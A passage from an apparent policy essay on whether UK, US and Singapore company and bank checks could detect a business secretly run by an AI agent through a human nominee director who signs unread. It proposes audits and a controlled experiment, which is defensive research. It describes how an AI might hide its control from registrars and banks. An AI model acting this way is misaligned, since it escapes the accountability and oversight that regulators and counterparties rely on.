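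The company lawyers have the stronger argument on the law. A director who signs without deciding is in breach of duty, and even the court that released the Weavering directors from liability said so. The campaigners' argument is stronger on what happens after a breach. It would be much clearer how the old cases apply if a court made a solvent director pay for a loss caused by an AI's decision that the director had approved unread, especially if the court explained what a proper review would have caught.

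Data on ordinary nominees would be more useful still, but nobody seems to have published how many of them courts ban or order to pay, or how much they end up paying. If a nominee has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50,000 bill, the expected cost is $50, more than half of a $90 fee. If the chance is closer to 1 in 50,000, the expected cost is only $1, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter anyone from signing.

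## Whether official checks can tell a real controller from a nominee

A nominee's chance of being held liable depends largely on whether anyone notices that the nominee isn't in charge. Liquidators may notice after a company has failed, as they did in *Weavering*, but by then much of the money has gone. Registrars, banks and company formation firms see the nominee's name much earlier. If their checks could show that a director was a nominee, the cousin who signs whatever the lamp shop's agent proposes would risk liability from the start.

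### Identity checks in the UK

The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 requires identity checks on company directors, people with significant control (PSCs) and members of limited liability partnerships. Many people waited to verify their identity until late in the year-long transition that began in November 2025. Official figures show that only 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had given the registrar their verified identity by the end of June (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their yearly confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

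The register has become more accurate as a result. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments and over 75,000 corrections to personal data. According to Cogency Global's *Director ID Verification in the UK* (2026), the registrar has also removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024 under the Act's wider reforms. An investigator who writes to a director is now more likely to reach them. But these figures cover names and addresses, so they don't show how many of the 12 million appointments belong to nominees.

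The first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, show that the offence does not test who controls a company. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307 in September 2026. One had taken part in board decisions and signed the accounts without verifying her identity. The court gave the largest fine to her fellow director, who had verified his own identity but let her keep acting as a director. The cousin, who does none of a director's work but has a genuine passport, would have committed no offence under these rules.

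The check should work much better against impersonation, the purpose Companies House gives for it. It also helps detect willing nominees who serve many companies. Harrison Drury's *Six months into Companies House identity verification process* explains that each person verifies once and gives the same personal code for every company. The nominee whom the Guardian found behind more than 1,200 companies had 12 addresses on the UK register, which made her look like several people. With one code, the registrar could count all her UK posts in one search. The search would not pick out the cousin, who has only one company.

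Some people connected to a company still don't have to verify their identity. Under the timetable in DLA Piper's *Identity verification and other company law aspects* (2025), the officers of companies registered as controllers were not due to verify until later in 2026 or 2027. Mishcon de Reya expects checks on the individuals who deliver documents to begin no earlier than November 2027. Until then, Companies House can know who the lamp shop's director is without knowing which person or AI system sends in its filings.

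The UK's rules on people with significant control (PSCs) require companies to report who controls them. Companies House gives the example of a relative who no longer runs a family company but still approves its major decisions. But the company decides whom to name, so the lamp shop could falsely name the cousin as its owner too, and the cousin would still pass the identity check.

### The end of ownership reports for American companies

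For about a year, a US rule could have given federal investigators the founder's name. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, many corporations and LLCs had to report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, from 1 January 2024 (Weber and Issar 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* describes the reports as covering owners, officers and others in control. A Delaware LLC would have had to give FinCEN information that Delaware never requires.

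In March 2025 an interim FinCEN rule exempted American companies and individuals from beneficial ownership reporting. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption would be permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held on Americans. The final rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report, but only on people who are not US persons. If the lamp shop's founder is American, the shop would not have to report the founder, whether the shop was formed in the US or abroad.

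The Treasury argues that the reports burdened millions of law-abiding owners. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that domestic companies may have to report again. Their exemption is an agency rule, and the Act itself is still law.

How much the change helps nominees is debatable. Companies wrote these reports about themselves, so one willing to name a false director could also have named a false owner. The database would have been most useful for comparing records. An investigator could have searched for one name across every state and found, for example, the same person listed as controlling 900 LLCs. They could also have compared a company's report with the responsible party on its tax-number application and asked about any difference. Without the reports, the main places left to look for a name are the tax record and the bank's own file.

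### The person a bank writes down

American banks still have to ask who controls a business customer. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* says banks and brokers must identify and verify every individual who owns 25% or more of a company, and one individual who controls it. DLA Piper (2026) describes the controller as someone with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or otherwise direct" the company.

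This question is about control, but a company can answer it with a job title. If the cousin is the lamp shop's president, the cousin has significant responsibility for managing it, even if they never use it. The bank would check the cousin's identity and record the name. It would also record the founder as the owner, so the founder would be missing from the file only if someone also lied about who owns the shares.

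The latest changes mostly affect how often banks ask about a company's owners and controller. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify the same people again every time a company opened another account. A bank can now rely on the customer's confirmation, even a spoken one, that the old details are still right (Mayer Brown, 2026). It has to check again if the customer can't confirm this, or if the bank knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on the old details.

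On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule itself, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risks justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. None of this would help a bank find out whether the person it has recorded runs the company.

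WilmerHale welcomes the relief, arguing that repeated checks on the same customer add little, which is probably true for most companies. The relief matters more for Bayern's method, in which the founder resigns after opening the account, because the bank no longer has another occasion to ask for documents when the company opens a second account.

Banks must also understand what an account is for and watch it for suspicious transactions. This monitoring is the closest the American system comes to checking who controls a company, because a bank can see whose login approves the payments. But bank staff are looking for signs of crime, and an account that pays lamp suppliers and receives money from lamp buyers looks normal whether a human or an AI agent decides which lamps to sell.

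### The Global Shell Games experiment

How well the rules work also depends on the firms that apply them. In about 2010–11, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that form companies for a fee. Posing as customers, they emailed the firms to ask what a company would cost and what identity documents a customer would have to send. Their report *Global Shell Games* describes more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), analyses 7,146 of these emails.

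The customers were 21 invented consultants with common names from different countries. They said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and some of the wording, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They approached each provider twice, at least three months apart.

The researchers classed a reply as fully compliant if the provider required an authenticated copy of government photo identification, partly compliant if it would accept an ordinary scan, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any identification. About 61% of the emails received no answer. Of the 2,781 replies, 616, or 22%, came from providers that wanted no identification, and nearly half came from providers that did not insist on an authenticated copy. Excluding the 747 refusals, the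 share that wanted no identification was 30%.

American providers did much worse. They answered only 660 of 2,996 emails, and 324 of those answers were refusals. Of the other 336, 274 asked for no identification. A customer looking for an untraceable company would have had to try an average of about 10 providers in the rich countries of the OECD, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less.

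The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. The results are shares of all approaches, including those that nobody answered.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted authenticated identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

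Findley and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the small increase in non-compliance, because the pool of providers had changed. But governments tightened the rules in the decade between the two rounds, and the experiment showed no improvement in compliance. In both rounds, providers treated risky and ordinary customers much the same.

There is some evidence that laws affect how careful providers are. When the researchers scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions, those with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful providers. But the laws accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between jurisdictions. The most important exception was the United States, where providers were far laxer than one would expect from its laws.

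The invented consultants existed only as names and email accounts, so an AI agent could presumably have received the same offers. However, the researchers counted offers, and getting from an offer to a working company with a bank account takes further steps. The British results also predate the rule that directors must verify their identities before a UK company can be formed. A new round could test the accountants and other firms that Companies House has authorised to do those checks. Their customers would be much like the invented consultants, and British providers did especially poorly in the first round.

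Even perfect results would not have shown that providers could tell who controls a company. If the cousin had sent one of these emails with a certified passport, a provider that accepted it would have counted as fully compliant.

### Singapore's rules for nominees

Singapore has tried to regulate nominees openly rather than rely on identity checks to expose them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024 to come into effect* reports that new rules on nominee directors for hire came into force on 9 June 2025. Nobody may act as a nominee director "by way of business" unless a registered corporate service provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper. *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*, by the company regulator ACRA, explains that the Act also requires registration by firms that were previously exempt because they filed nothing with the regulator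 for their customers. Providers and their senior managers can be fined for breaching anti-money-laundering rules.

A companion law makes nominees tell ACRA, the regulator, that they are nominees and who nominated them. EY's *Corporate secretarial update* (2024) adds that the company's public profile shows the director's nominee status, but only public agencies can see the full details. A supplier could learn that the cousin was acting for someone, and the police could learn that that person was the founder.

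This is the only one of these systems in which a truthful filing would show that the named director is not really in charge. A nominee who conceals this also breaks a specific rule, so a prosecutor can act before there is a fraud or a bankruptcy. But the system depends on nominees identifying themselves, which is hardest to expect from those with the most to hide. It also has no obvious way to record an AI as the nominator. If the cousin took instructions only from the agent, there might be no person to enter in that role, and the cousin could argue that a director who follows software is not a nominee.

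The fitness test would not fill that gap. Yuen Law's *Corporate Service Providers Act* lists criteria from the regulator's guidelines, including criminal record, bankruptcy, professional misconduct and serious negligence. A provider could use them to turn away a fraudster, but an honest retired teacher who signs every document without reading it would pass easily.

If the rules work, the regulator's records should show more directors declaring themselves as nominees and fewer serving very large numbers of companies without a declaration. A rise in declarations alone would be weaker evidence, because it might come only from respectable firms that had never hidden what they did.

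### Existence, uniqueness and control

Official checks can establish three separate facts: that the named person exists, that the same person is linked to several companies, and that the named person controls the company.

| Check | Existence | Uniqueness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK identity verification | Yes | Yes, through one personal code | No |
| US bank rule | Yes | Only among that bank's customers | A title may be enough, though account activity can give clues |
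| Formation agent's check | Yes, if the agent asks for proof | Only among that agent's customers | No |
| Singapore's nominee rules | Partly, through the provider's vetting | Yes, for nominees who declare themselves | Only if the nominee admits to acting for someone |

The IRS's automatic checks go no further than existence. No system here tests control directly.

This weakens a comparison in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which proposed the A-corp. The paper likens tying an AI's actions to a human to banks' "know your customer" rules. Under its proposal, each A-corp would attach a digital certificate to everything it does, which should reliably show which company acted. But the certificate would lead only to the recorded owner, and banks and formation agents have struggled for years to find out who controls a company from behind that owner.

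Combining records seems more promising than strengthening any one check. A&O Shearman's *Companies House progress report on implementation of ECCTA 2023* (2026) describes more data sharing with the tax authority and the Insolvency Service. Suppose the register lists the cousin as sole director, the cousin has a full-time job elsewhere, and every payment from the company's account is made through a login the cousin has never used. None of these facts proves much alone, but together they would justify a visit.

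### How to test whether the checks would expose an AI

An audit could start with the directors already on the register. Officials would choose some at random and others because they direct many companies, then interview them without notice. A working director of a small shop should be able to say what it sold last month, who can move its money, and which proposal they last rejected. Officials would compare the answers with bank and tax records. The interviews would have to be in person, since an agent could easily supply answers over the phone.

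Selecting directors at random would let officials estimate how common nominees are, which they can't do from lists of suspicious directors. It would also show how many genuine directors the interview wrongly flags. Suppose a million companies have one director each, 1% of those directors are nominees, and the interview flags 90% of nominees and 5% of genuine directors. It would flag 9,000 nominees and 49,500 genuine directors, so about 15% of those flagged would be nominees. Officials could use such a test to choose whom to investigate, but failing it wouldn't be enough evidence to punish someone.

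An experiment would answer the question about AI more directly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) describe a related study that tests how well banks screen out criminals' money. A registrar and a group of banks could adapt this by letting volunteers set up small, harmless companies without telling the staff who check them. The director would make the decisions in some companies and sign for a hidden human or an AI agent in others. All the directors would be real people with verified identities. The registrar would have to authorise the study because unauthorised false filings could be crimes.

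After a year, the researchers would count how many companies in each group had been questioned about who controlled them. With about 140 companies per group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 5% of one group and 15% of another had been questioned. If staff questioned the AI-run companies no more often than the genuine ones, the checks would be useless for detecting hidden AI control. If staff questioned companies with hidden human controllers more often than the AI-run ones, they would probably be relying on traces that human owners leave, such as personal spending from the company's account.

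Neither study would clarify what counts as control. The lamp shop's founder, for example, could shut the business down tomorrow but would fail the interview because they don't know what it sold last month.
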